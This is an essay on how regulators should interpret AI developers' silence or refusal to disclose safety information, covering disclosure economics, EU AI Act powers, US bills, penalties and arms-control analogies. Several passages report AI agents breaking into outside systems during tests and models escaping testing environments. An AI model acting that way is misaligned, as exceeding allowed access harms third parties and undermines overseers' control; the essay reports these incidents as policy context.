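The left side is what the company gets by proving its score, minus the disclosure cost c. The right side is the average score of the silent companies, whose scores lie between 0 and x. The solution is x = 2c. When c is 10 points, companies with scores below 20 stay silent, and when c is 20 points, those below 40 do. The regulator can no longer assume that a silent company has the worst possible record, though it can still assume a fairly bad one.

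In this version, disclosure harms every company equally, which is clearly not true of AI developers. A company with the best training methods has the most to lose by describing them, even if its safety record is excellent. Byrne's committee could learn little about Anthropic's safety from the refusal alone, because a leading developer would want to protect evidence about the speed of its research whether or not it was being careful.

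Some disclosures would harm the public as well as the company. A full record of how a model helped a tester plan a biological attack might help a real attacker. A detailed list of the gaps in a company's security would help anyone who wanted to steal the model's weights. A regulator should want the company to keep such details out of public documents, so the regulator can't treat their absence as a sign of guilt. The risks are much smaller when the company reports to the regulator in confidence, unless the regulator's own security is poor.

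The second premise also fails because safety is hard to prove. A test can show that a model can do something dangerous, but a good result may only mean that the testers missed something. Anthropic faced this problem when its tests for biological risk were inconclusive. In the scoring example, a company whose true score is 80 may be unable to prove anything above 50, however open it is.

The first and third premises fail when a company might not know its own record. Ronald Dye, another accounting scholar, studied this problem in 1985. In his model, the audience can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news, and a manager with no news can't prove it.

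Suppose 100 companies have scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, but 25 of them never ran the tests. Unravelling now stops at a score of about 33:

- The 25 untested companies have to stay silent. Their average score, if anyone measured it, would be 50.
- Of the 75 tested companies, the 25 with scores below 33 choose to stay silent. Their average is about 17.
- The average for all 50 silent companies is about 33, so a tested company just below that level gains nothing by speaking.

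Half the silent companies are hiding a bad result and half have no result, and the regulator can't tell which are which. If it is lenient with companies that have no results, a company that expects a bad score has a reason not to test. The regulator can remove that reason by requiring companies to run the test as well as report the result, so that not testing is also a breach.

Companies also have several audiences, which the simple model does not include. Evidence that AI is doubling the speed of a company's research might please investors and alarm a regulator. The company could withhold this evidence from the regulator while hinting at it to investors, so the regulator should also read what the company tells its investors.

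### How people read silence

The fourth premise is about the audience, and economists have tested it in the laboratory. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had pairs of people play a game. The sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

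If everyone reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom assumed, senders would reveal every number above 1, and receivers would guess 1 whenever a sender said nothing. The experiment's results only partly matched this prediction. Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, as the theory predicts, but many receivers were not sceptical enough when a sender said nothing. Senders predicted the receivers' guesses accurately on average, and those who expected high guesses withheld more.

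Withholding benefits senders when their audience is trusting. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that senders hide every 1 and half of the 2s, so the average hidden number is about 1.3. If a receiver guesses 2 after a silence, every sender with a 1 gains a point by staying silent, and a sender with a 2 loses nothing.

The receivers made this mistake when they did not get repeated feedback. If they had learned the hidden number after each round, they could have noticed that silence usually meant a low one. A regulator rarely gets such feedback, because it may never find out what a silent company was hiding. It does have advantages over the receivers, such as expert staff and the power to ask again. Still, the experiment gives some reason to expect that a regulator would be too trusting at first, especially if it has not yet caught a company hiding something. An article on VoxEU, an economics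 site, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence".

### How much suspicion a silence justifies

How suspicious a regulator should be depends mainly on how often *compliant* projects stay silent. Imagine 1,000 large AI projects, of which 100 fail the safety standard. All the numbers here are invented. The regulator asks every project for its safety record, and 90 of the 100 non-compliant projects don't answer. If a share s of the compliant projects also stay silent, the chance that a silent project is non-compliant is

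P = (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × s)

| Share of compliant projects that stay silent | Compliant and silent | Non-compliant and silent | Chance that a silent project is non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 90 | 33% |
| 5% | 45 | 90 | 67% |
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 91% |

The non-compliant projects behave the same way in all three rows. If a fifth of the compliant projects don't answer, most silent projects are compliant, but if almost all compliant projects answer, a silent project is probably non-compliant.

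The result also depends on how common non-compliance is. If only 10 of the 1,000 projects failed the standard, and 5% of the compliant ones stayed silent, the chance that a silent project is non-compliant would be about 15% instead of 67%. A regulator that already suspects an industry will judge its silent projects more harshly than one that trusts it, so regulators should state their starting estimates openly and let others dispute them.

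An answer is evidence that a project is compliant, just as silence is evidence that it isn't. In the middle row, only 10 of the 865 projects that answer are non-compliant, or about 1%. But those ten may have given misleading answers like Quillback's, so the regulator still has to check some of the projects that cooperate.

Even if the regulator is 91% sure that a project fails the standard, the chance that the project is dangerous could be much lower, because a project can fail by skipping a required test on a harmless model. A response as drastic as the ones Karnofsky described would need evidence of the danger itself.

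### Making it easy to answer

A legal duty to report makes silence more informative because it gives compliant projects a reason to answer. When reporting is voluntary, a careful company may stay silent because its lawyers advise it to, nobody else has answered, or the form would take a month to complete. A voluntary scheme will therefore tend to resemble the first row of the table. Adding a clear duty moves the scheme towards the third row, provided that harmless companies understand the duty and can meet it.

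What a refusal shows depends heavily on the wording of the request. A company asked to share "relevant safety information" can reasonably wonder what that includes. A better request names the tests, the date and the office that will receive the results, and lets the company reply "we did not run this test". The company then has to admit that it did not run the test or lie about whether it did, so it can no longer pass as one of the untested companies in Dye's model by staying silent.

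The regulator also has to make answering less commercially risky. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, suggest dividing the information by recipient. Only government bodies would see commercially sensitive details of how a developer trains and uses its models. Information about test results, accidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to only those developers that share their own. A company that withheld information would not receive its rivals' safety findings, so it would have a reason to take part even without a legal penalty.

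This division would answer much of the trade-secret objection, though Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap. For example, a method for making a model follow instructions is both a safeguard and a commercial advantage. The recipient must also be able to protect what it receives, and Kolt and colleagues want government recipients to have strong information security, technical skill, legal authority and independence.

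It may be unwise to send a frontier developer's research secrets to a parliamentary committee, even in confidence. White mentions that Anthropic already works with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute could read the unredacted report and tell the committee whether METR's conclusions follow from it. If Anthropic also refused that arrangement, it could no longer cite the risk of a leak from the committee as its reason, and its silence would be more suspicious.

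Non-compliant projects may also respond to a duty. Suppose it persuades half of the 90 silent ones in the third row to report honestly. Silence then becomes slightly weaker evidence of non-compliance, since 45 of the 54 silent projects are non-compliant, or 83%. But the regulator has gained 45 admissions it can act on. If those projects lie instead, the regulator is worse off, because it has false reports where it could previously see that information was missing.

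### Iraq before 2003

Governments can also be too suspicious of silence. In November 2002 the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which required Iraq to fully account for its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes and to cooperate fully with inspectors. In December Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages, which left many old questions open, including what had happened to chemical and biological agents it had once produced. Hans Blix, who led the UN's chemical and biological inspectors, told the Council in January 2003 that Iraq still did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament.

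The American and British governments treated these gaps, along with intelligence that later proved wrong, as strong evidence of hidden weapons. They invaded in March. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles. It concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991.

Several premises of the disclosure argument did not hold for Iraq, which had reasons to be evasive even though it had disarmed. It could not easily prove its record, because it had destroyed many weapons in secret and could not fully document what it had done. It also had more than one audience. The Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to satisfy the UN while leaving Iran unsure whether Iraq still had such weapons.

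A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why Iraq's evasion should have been treated as weak evidence of hidden weapons. Suppose a government like Iraq's would obstruct inspectors 95% of the time if it had weapons and 70% of the time if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, so an analyst who began with a 50% chance of hidden weapons should have raised it to about 58%.

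The Iraqi case also shows that a clear duty to report makes silence stronger evidence of wrongdoing only if an innocent party can comply. Resolution 1441 was fairly clear, and Iraq breached its duty to cooperate. But Iraq would have struggled to meet that duty even if it had no banned weapons, so its silence was not good evidence that it had them.

The resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq, as defenders of the invasion could point out. There are good reasons for such a rule, since inspectors can't search every building in a country. But the rule determines who should bear the consequences when a question stays open, and doesn't make it any more likely that hidden weapons exist.

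Inspectors were also collecting better evidence than Iraq's declarations provided. By March 2003 they had carried out hundreds of inspections without finding stockpiles, and Iraq had begun to cooperate more actively. Each time they found nothing at a suspected site, the estimated likelihood that Iraq had stockpiles should have fallen at least a little. The governments preparing to invade tended instead to attribute the lack of findings to Iraq's skill at hiding things, which could explain almost any result.

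An AI company could put a regulator in a similar position. Suppose Quillback routinely deletes its test logs after six months, and the regulator asks for them in the seventh. Quillback can't prove that the tests went well, and a guilty company would give the same explanation. If the law required Quillback to keep the logs, the regulator can establish a breach without knowing anything about the model. Quillback still has the weights, so testing the model would be a better way to find out whether it is dangerous.

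## What regulators can do when a company withholds information

A regulator can respond to a missing or evasive answer in many ways, from sending a letter to taking the company's model off the market. Stronger responses should require more evidence. A regulator can fine a company for silence without knowing anything about its model, because the offence is the failure to answer. But it should not ban the model for silence alone, since careful companies also have reasons to stay silent.

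| Response | Evidence it should need | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A reason to think the project exists | Everywhere |
| Binding order | A legal duty and a specific missing item | EU; California, through the attorney general's subpoenas |
| Presumption that the law covers the project | An unanswered order, plus outside evidence of the project's size | Trade law, but not yet AI law |
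| Fine for the silence | Proof that the company had to answer, could have, and didn't | EU; California, for documents its law requires |
| Inspection or compelled model test | An inadequate answer or a specific sign of danger | EU, for model tests; Illinois, for audits from 2028 |
| Limit on release or training | A bad test result, or a refusal to allow the test | EU, for release; only proposed for training |
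| Loss of chips or cloud services | Serious danger and defiance of earlier orders | Only proposed as a response to silence |

A large chip order is enough reason for a regulator to question a company, because an innocent company loses only the time it takes to reply. A binding order must rest on a legal duty to disclose and should specify the missing information.

American trade law shows how a presumption could work. If a foreign firm under investigation for selling goods at unfairly low prices doesn't cooperate as well as it could, the Commerce Department may choose the available facts that count against the firm. When a company withholds information about an AI project, a regulator could similarly presume that the project exceeds the compute threshold if its chip orders make that plausible. The company could rebut the presumption with its cloud bills. But the presumption should determine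 only which duties apply, because treating it as proof of danger would repeat the mistake that governments made over Iraq.

A regulator worried about a particular model should often compel a test before imposing a fine. A test is more intrusive, but a fine may not give the regulator any new information about the model. If the company refuses the test, the regulator can reasonably put a temporary hold on the model's release, but should wait for evidence about the model itself before banning it permanently.

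Cutting off a company's chips or cloud services would affect all its work, including harmless work for customers. *CA SB1047*, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have required operators of large computing clusters to assess whether a customer intended to train a model covered by the bill, and to be able to shut off that customer's computing resources. American export controls can already deprive a foreign company of chips, but they are based on national security and foreign policy, not on a failure to answer safety questions.

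A regulator can't work through these steps in order during an emergency, such as when an agent is still loose on outside networks. *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

### The EU's powers, article by article

The EU's AI Act already includes most of these responses. The Commission applies them to general-purpose models through its AI Office, under four articles.

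Article 91 lets the Commission request the documents that the Act requires and any other information it needs to check compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before the request is sent. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

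Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the information it has collected is insufficient to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk. The Office can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including source code. An evasive answer can therefore lead to an evaluation even if the Commission has no evidence that the model is dangerous.

Article 93 lets the Commission tell a company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. Before the Commission can demand that a company reduce a systemic risk, an evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal doesn't include that condition, so only the general requirement that measures be "necessary and appropriate" applies. The test for the strongest measure is therefore vaguer, although a court would probably expect good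 evidence for it.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can do this if the company intentionally or negligently breaches the rules, ignores a request, gives an incorrect or incomplete answer, refuses access to a model, or fails to carry out a corrective measure. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

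Quillback, the invented company from earlier sections, gave a misleading answer about its hacking tests. If it gave that answer to the Commission, it could face a fine even if the model turned out to be harmless.

These powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if a company doesn't answer a request by the deadline, the Commission can send a second one instead of fining the company immediately. A company that ignores the second request risks a fine.

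### The first requests

Until August 2026, the Commission had to rely on companies to volunteer access to their models. In May, OpenAI offered access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. By then, the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without discussing possible access to its models, according to Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026). A Commission spokesperson, quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, said that once the AI Office had its enforcement powers, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access".

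The powers took effect on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. In EU competition law, the same term refers to a request that a company can ignore without being fined, although it can be fined for a misleading answer.

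Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests from the EU. According to Euractiv, the 30 or so companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules, while the safety questions went to unnamed developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked these developers how they prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models, what access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitored models after release.

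Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv that the copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. Some developers didn't receive the safety questions, because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. The Commission sensibly treated a failure to publish or reply as a reason to ask formal questions.

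Over the summer, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Both companies told the Commission before the incidents became public, officials said in a report carried by Euronext. But the AI Office judged the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

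The date of those requests is less certain than most reports suggest. Virkkunen disclosed them in October and said they covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". These are almost the same subjects as in August, so at least some of the questions may date from then. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed in response, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

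No penalty has followed so far. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether those replies were complete.

The companies may also have a legal defence. The AI Act exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews asks whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute this. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.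 Until a court decides, a company could refuse to discuss its tests simply because its lawyers think the exemption applies, so the Commission could infer little from a refusal.

The Commission also needs staff to review companies' answers. Before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies and that the Commission could interview company staff during investigations. An open letter described by Uuk urges the EU to use its full range of powers and to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about compute and test results. Without that capacity, the Commission could fine a company for failing to respond but could miss false answers.

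### Penalties in California

California's SB 53 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement, or does not follow its own safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million while the bill was in progress, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

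The attorney general first has to notice that something is missing, and how easy that is depends on the document:

- Anyone can see that a company has released a model without a transparency report, though not always whether the model is large enough to need one.
- The Office of Emergency Services can notice a missing quarterly summary if it knows that the company is a large frontier developer. California has no register of these companies.
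- Nobody outside the company may know that an incident report is missing, because the incident itself may be secret.

New York is due to publish a list of large frontier developers from 2027. California could compare that list with the companies that have sent in their summaries, which could help it notice any that are missing.

Unreported incidents are harder to find. The Office of Emergency Services must let the public report incidents, so a victim could alert the state. Employees can go to the attorney general, who can then subpoena the company's records. But the same amendments that reduced the penalty also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. A contractor who tests a developer's models may know as much about an incident as an employee but have less protection for reporting it.

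### Bills in Congress

Several federal bills would fine companies for each day they withhold required information. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* summarises one that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July. Developers would have to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency the weights at least 21 days before release in the United States. A company that didn't comply would pay at least $100,000 a day while the model remained available. It could stop the fine by withdrawing the model, which is useful if the model is dangerous, but the fine would not apply to a model that the company never released.

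The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the same month, would cap fines at $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The US attorney general could enforce it, as could state attorneys general who opted in to receive reports. The bill also defines incidents more broadly than SB 53. *Congress moves at tech pace* lists unauthorised access to weights and loss of control of a model among the triggers that don't require harm. A company that concealed a theft of its weights would therefore owe a fine under this bill, but not necessarily in California.

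Senator Josh Hawley's bill, introduced in September 2025, would require a developer to provide code, training data and weights on request, and would bar it from deploying a covered model until it complied, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The fine would be at least $1 million a day.

In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz, Chris Coons, Katie Britt and James Lankford proposed a transparency bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules for certain AI companies (Gold, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, 2026). Senate negotiators were also discussing a separate draft that would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). That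 draft would also let the government block unsafe models, but it would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The override could remove California's penalties before the state has imposed any.

None of these bills is law, and any that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### Whether paying is cheaper than answering

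Suppose Quillback has $2 billion in annual revenue and is about to release a model that will raise its monthly revenue by 30%. Half of the extra revenue is profit. An honest answer to the regulator would delay the release by a month. The profit it keeps by not answering is

G = u × m × R ÷ 12

where u is the increase in revenue, m is the profit margin on it and R is annual revenue. That gives 0.3 × 0.5 × $2 billion ÷ 12, or $25 million. The table compares Quillback with a company 30 times its size, on the same invented assumptions.

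| | Quillback | Company with $60 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from avoiding a month's delay | $25 million | $750 million |
| California, maximum for one violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Warner's bill, minimum for 30 days | $3 million | $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act, maximum for one violation over 30 days | $30 million | $30 million |
| EU, maximum | $60 million | $1.8 billion |

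In California, paying the penalty would cost both companies much less than the delay. Even for a company with $500 million in revenue, where the penalty starts to apply, avoiding the delay would be worth about $6 million. The FRONTIER Act's daily fine could be barely enough to deter Quillback, but for a company with more than $2.4 billion in revenue, 30 days of the maximum fine for one violation would cost less than the delay.

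The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's revenue because it is set as a share of it. Quillback would still gain by staying silent if it thought its chance of paying the full fine was below 42% ($25 million ÷ $60 million). The percentage is the same for the larger company. If the new model raised revenue by only 5%, the delay would cost Quillback about $4 million. A 7% chance of the full EU fine would then be enough to deter it, but California's maximum would still be too low.

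Regulators are also unlikely to impose the maximum fine. In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for misleading it during its review of the WhatsApp purchase. The fine was about 0.4% of Facebook's revenue for the previous year and less than 1% of the announced purchase price of $19 billion. The Commission left its approval of the deal in place. A company that expects similar treatment can regard a fine as mostly a business expense.

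Losing access to the market is a stronger threat. If a fifth of Quillback's revenue came from the EU, again with a 50% margin, a withdrawal order would cost it nearly $17 million a month. The total would exceed the maximum fine in less than four months. A regulator could also set a daily fine as a share of revenue. On the assumptions above, the fine would have to be 15% of each day's revenue to cancel the gain from withholding information.

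This comparison applies only to a company that expects its answer to cause a delay. If Quillback's tests went well, answering might take a few days of staff time, and even a $1 million penalty would be a good reason to answer. A small fine can therefore get answers from companies with good test results, but not the most important answers, which come from companies that expect a delay.

### Self-incrimination and compelled speech

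A company might refuse to answer because the answer would prove that it broke the law. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment protects individuals from having to testify against themselves, but the Supreme Court has denied that protection to corporations since 1906. An engineer can still refuse to answer questions that could lead to their own prosecution, so a regulator will usually learn more by demanding the company's records.

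European companies have slightly more protection. In *Orkem*, a 1989 competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can make a company hand over facts and documents but cannot make it admit an infringement. If the courts apply the same rule to the AI Act, the Commission could ask Quillback which tests it ran and what the results were, but not ask it to confirm that its risk assessment was illegal.

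Compelled speech is a more serious objection in the United States. The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make a company speak, though courts are fairly tolerant of rules that require plain facts about a product. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld a block on the part of a California law that required online businesses to write reports assessing how their services might harm children. The state argued that the reports were confidential, but the court found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies give opinions on a contested subject.

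A developer could make the same argument against rules that require it to assess catastrophic risk. The state could reply that it has an unusually strong interest in preventing mass deaths. It could also ask for facts wherever possible, since the amount of compute, the date of a test and the number of tasks a model completed are safer to demand than an opinion on whether the model is acceptable. But a company can report those facts accurately without considering whether they together indicate a danger, so regulators want the assessment as well.

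### Secrets, newcomers and departures

Companies also fear that regulators will leak what they receive. The *Washington Examiner*'s *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports industry objections to the FRONTIER Act's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules. American law already offers some protection against deliberate disclosure. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it promises to keep a company's trade secrets confidential and then discloses them. But compensation would be a poor remedy if a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights from a government server, so a regulator should avoid holding copies of weights if it can test the model on the developer's premises.

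The burden on newcomers depends on how the law sets its fines. In the EU, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of revenue, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 million in revenue could be fined up to 75% of it. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it is unlikely to fine a start-up that much for a late form, but investors may still worry about the maximum. The European Union acknowledged in a 2026 regulation amending the AI Act that fast-growing medium-sized firms also need proportionate treatment. For a new company, a regulator could start with a short form and a warning, and save large fines for false answers.

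A company can also leave, but it would escape the EU's powers over its models only by no longer offering them there. Moving its headquarters would make no difference. In the earlier example, Quillback earns $200 million a year in profit from European customers, so leaving to avoid a single $60 million fine would make little sense. Leaving would be easier for a company with few European customers. A state with a small market can therefore demand less than the EU can, unless it acts with others.

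### Confidential filing and protected audits

Confidential filing partly answers the objection about secrets, because the company sends the full record to a regulator that keeps it from competitors and the public. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have required developers to give the attorney general access to their unredacted safety plans.

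For the most sensitive material, an auditor could read the records at the company's offices without copying them. The regulator would send specific questions, such as whether the company stopped its hacking tests early, and the auditor would return short answers. The company could correct factual errors and ask for narrow redactions, but it could not block the conclusions. It would also have to preserve the records in case a court needed them.

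The FRONTIER Act would create a similar system, in which a Commerce Department official would license independent verification organisations and each very large frontier developer would have to hire one and give it access to unredacted material. Because developers would choose their own auditors, an auditor known for asking difficult questions might lose clients. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill partly addresses this by ordering the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report each year on whether the auditors remain independent.

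An auditor would also need access to more than the company's finished reports. OpenAI did not record its agent's June break-in at the Australian Medicare portal until August, so an auditor who asked for its incident reports in July would have had to search the agent's raw logs to discover the break-in.

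## Undeclared projects run or protected by states

A regulator can make a company answer because courts and police will enforce its demands, but no court can do the same to a government. A government can run an AI project inside its armed forces and classify everything about it without breaking its own laws. It can protect a private company's project in the same way. New York and Illinois don't apply their AI laws to government bodies, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

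Suppose the home government of Quillback, the invented company from earlier sections, takes over the company's next training run, moves the chips to an air base and forbids the staff to talk. The AI Office would then have no one it could fine. Foreign intelligence services may still notice the project, but the service that looks hardest probably belongs to a rival country. It may exaggerate what it finds, and other countries will suspect it of exaggerating even when it doesn't. The base also holds ordinary military secrets, so the government would want to keep foreign inspectors out even if the AI project were harmless.

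Arms control negotiators have faced this problem for decades. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how, in early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union differed mainly over how many on-site inspections a complete ban on nuclear tests should allow. The United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that August still allowed underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

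### Routine inspections and the North Korean refusal

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards run by the IAEA. Each state declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the state's records, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved it between visits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from earlier sections, cites more than 700 monitored facilities, 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

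These visits check what a state has declared and reveal much less about what it has left out. If the IAEA thinks a declaration is inadequate, it can request a *special inspection* at other locations. It can't force the state to admit inspectors, but its board can find the state in breach and report it to the UN Security Council.

North Korea tested this procedure. In May 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, in 1990. The IAEA's samples indicated that it had done so several times, and so might have more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite images also showed two sites that looked like undeclared stores of nuclear waste, which might have settled the question. Events then moved quickly:

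- On 9 February 1993, Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, requested a special inspection of both sites.
- North Korea refused, saying that they were military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme.
- On 25 February the IAEA's board gave it a month to comply.
- On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty, which requires three months' notice.
- On 1 April the board found it in breach and reported it to the Security Council.
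- On 11 May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider, but imposed no sanctions.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear complex, then negotiated a deal that froze plutonium production there for about eight years. The deal postponed the disputed inspection, which never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

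This refusal was much stronger evidence than Iraq's evasions a decade later, because the IAEA already had samples that contradicted the declaration and had asked to see two specific sites. Even with this evidence, the IAEA could not force access, but other governments had a reason to bargain, and the freeze they obtained was worth having.

### Wider access, and a power that nobody has used

The IAEA had also missed a secret Iraqi nuclear programme that came to light in 1991. In May 1997 its board approved a model for an additional protocol, under which a state declares much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. More than 140 states have such a protocol in force. But a state can decline to adopt one. Iran applied its protocol provisionally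 and stopped in 2021.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, goes further. Any member can demand a *challenge inspection* of any place in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. The inspected state has no right to refuse, though it can cover sensitive equipment and limit which rooms the inspectors see. It must let them inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

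No member has ever demanded such an inspection. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned about the site, will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, and can expect a demand in return. The lack of demands could mean that the threat alone deters cheating, as defenders of the procedure say, or that members are afraid to make them.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Like nuclear material, AI chips can be made in only a few factories, and inspectors have experience monitoring factories. A 1987 missile treaty let American and Soviet inspectors stand at the gates of a former missile plant and weigh, or sometimes X-ray, large vehicles as they left, without entering the plant. Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips, is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement that includes the United States. The draft treaty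 suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

Chips are far more common than plutonium, however. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and few facilities have a legitimate reason to hold that much. The world has about 20 million frontier AI chips, nearly all in ordinary commercial use.

Nuclear work also leaves physical evidence, which is how the IAEA detected North Korea's false declaration. Training an AI model leaves no chemical trace, so a chip that trained a forbidden model last month looks the same as one that answered customers' questions, unless there is a trustworthy record of what it ran.

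Software is also easy to copy and move. An operator could send a one-terabyte model over a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes. A state with 24 hours' warning of an inspection would struggle to remove 29,000 chips without foreign satellites detecting it, but it could delete the logs and transfer the model. Inspectors might therefore prove that a secret data centre existed without learning what the state had trained there.

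Scher and Thiergart assume that the most serious cheating will come from well-resourced states, and conclude that monitors may have to watch even fairly small data centres. They also suggest that countries could agree to build AI systems that refuse to help violate a treaty. If such systems did much of the work in a secret project, their refusal would seriously hinder it, though a government that controlled the weights could try to train them to comply.

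### Certifying states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify states rather than companies. It would judge whether a state's oversight of AI met an agreed standard. National regulators would still deal with the companies, so fewer technical secrets would cross borders.

Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified state, and could stop selling AI chips to that state. The organisation might also require members to enforce these bans to keep their own certificates. Sanctions usually fail because each country hopes another will bear the cost. Under this requirement, countries would have to coordinate to avoid punishing a violator.

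The main ground for suspicion in this scheme is weak national oversight. A state that kept the organisation's assessors out presumably could not get a certificate, and importing countries would then apply the trade bans. The bans could work well against a small country that depends on trade, but they would be much harder to use against the United States or China, because so many goods will soon involve AI from one or the other.

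The proposal covers only civilian AI. It excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for the military or intelligence services, because Trager and colleagues expected civilian risks to arise first and military arms control to take longer. That is a sensible place to start, but under this scope Quillback's government could keep its certificate while the chips ran at the air base.

### A treaty with limits on training

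The 2025 draft treaty covers governments' own projects. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Existing models could receive no more than 10²³ operations of further training. States would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips and move it into a declared facility. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days. The draft would also restrict research that makes training more efficient.

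Unauthorised development above these limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose. This means inspectors don't have to argue about motives, but the rule would treat a careless university the same way as a secret military programme.

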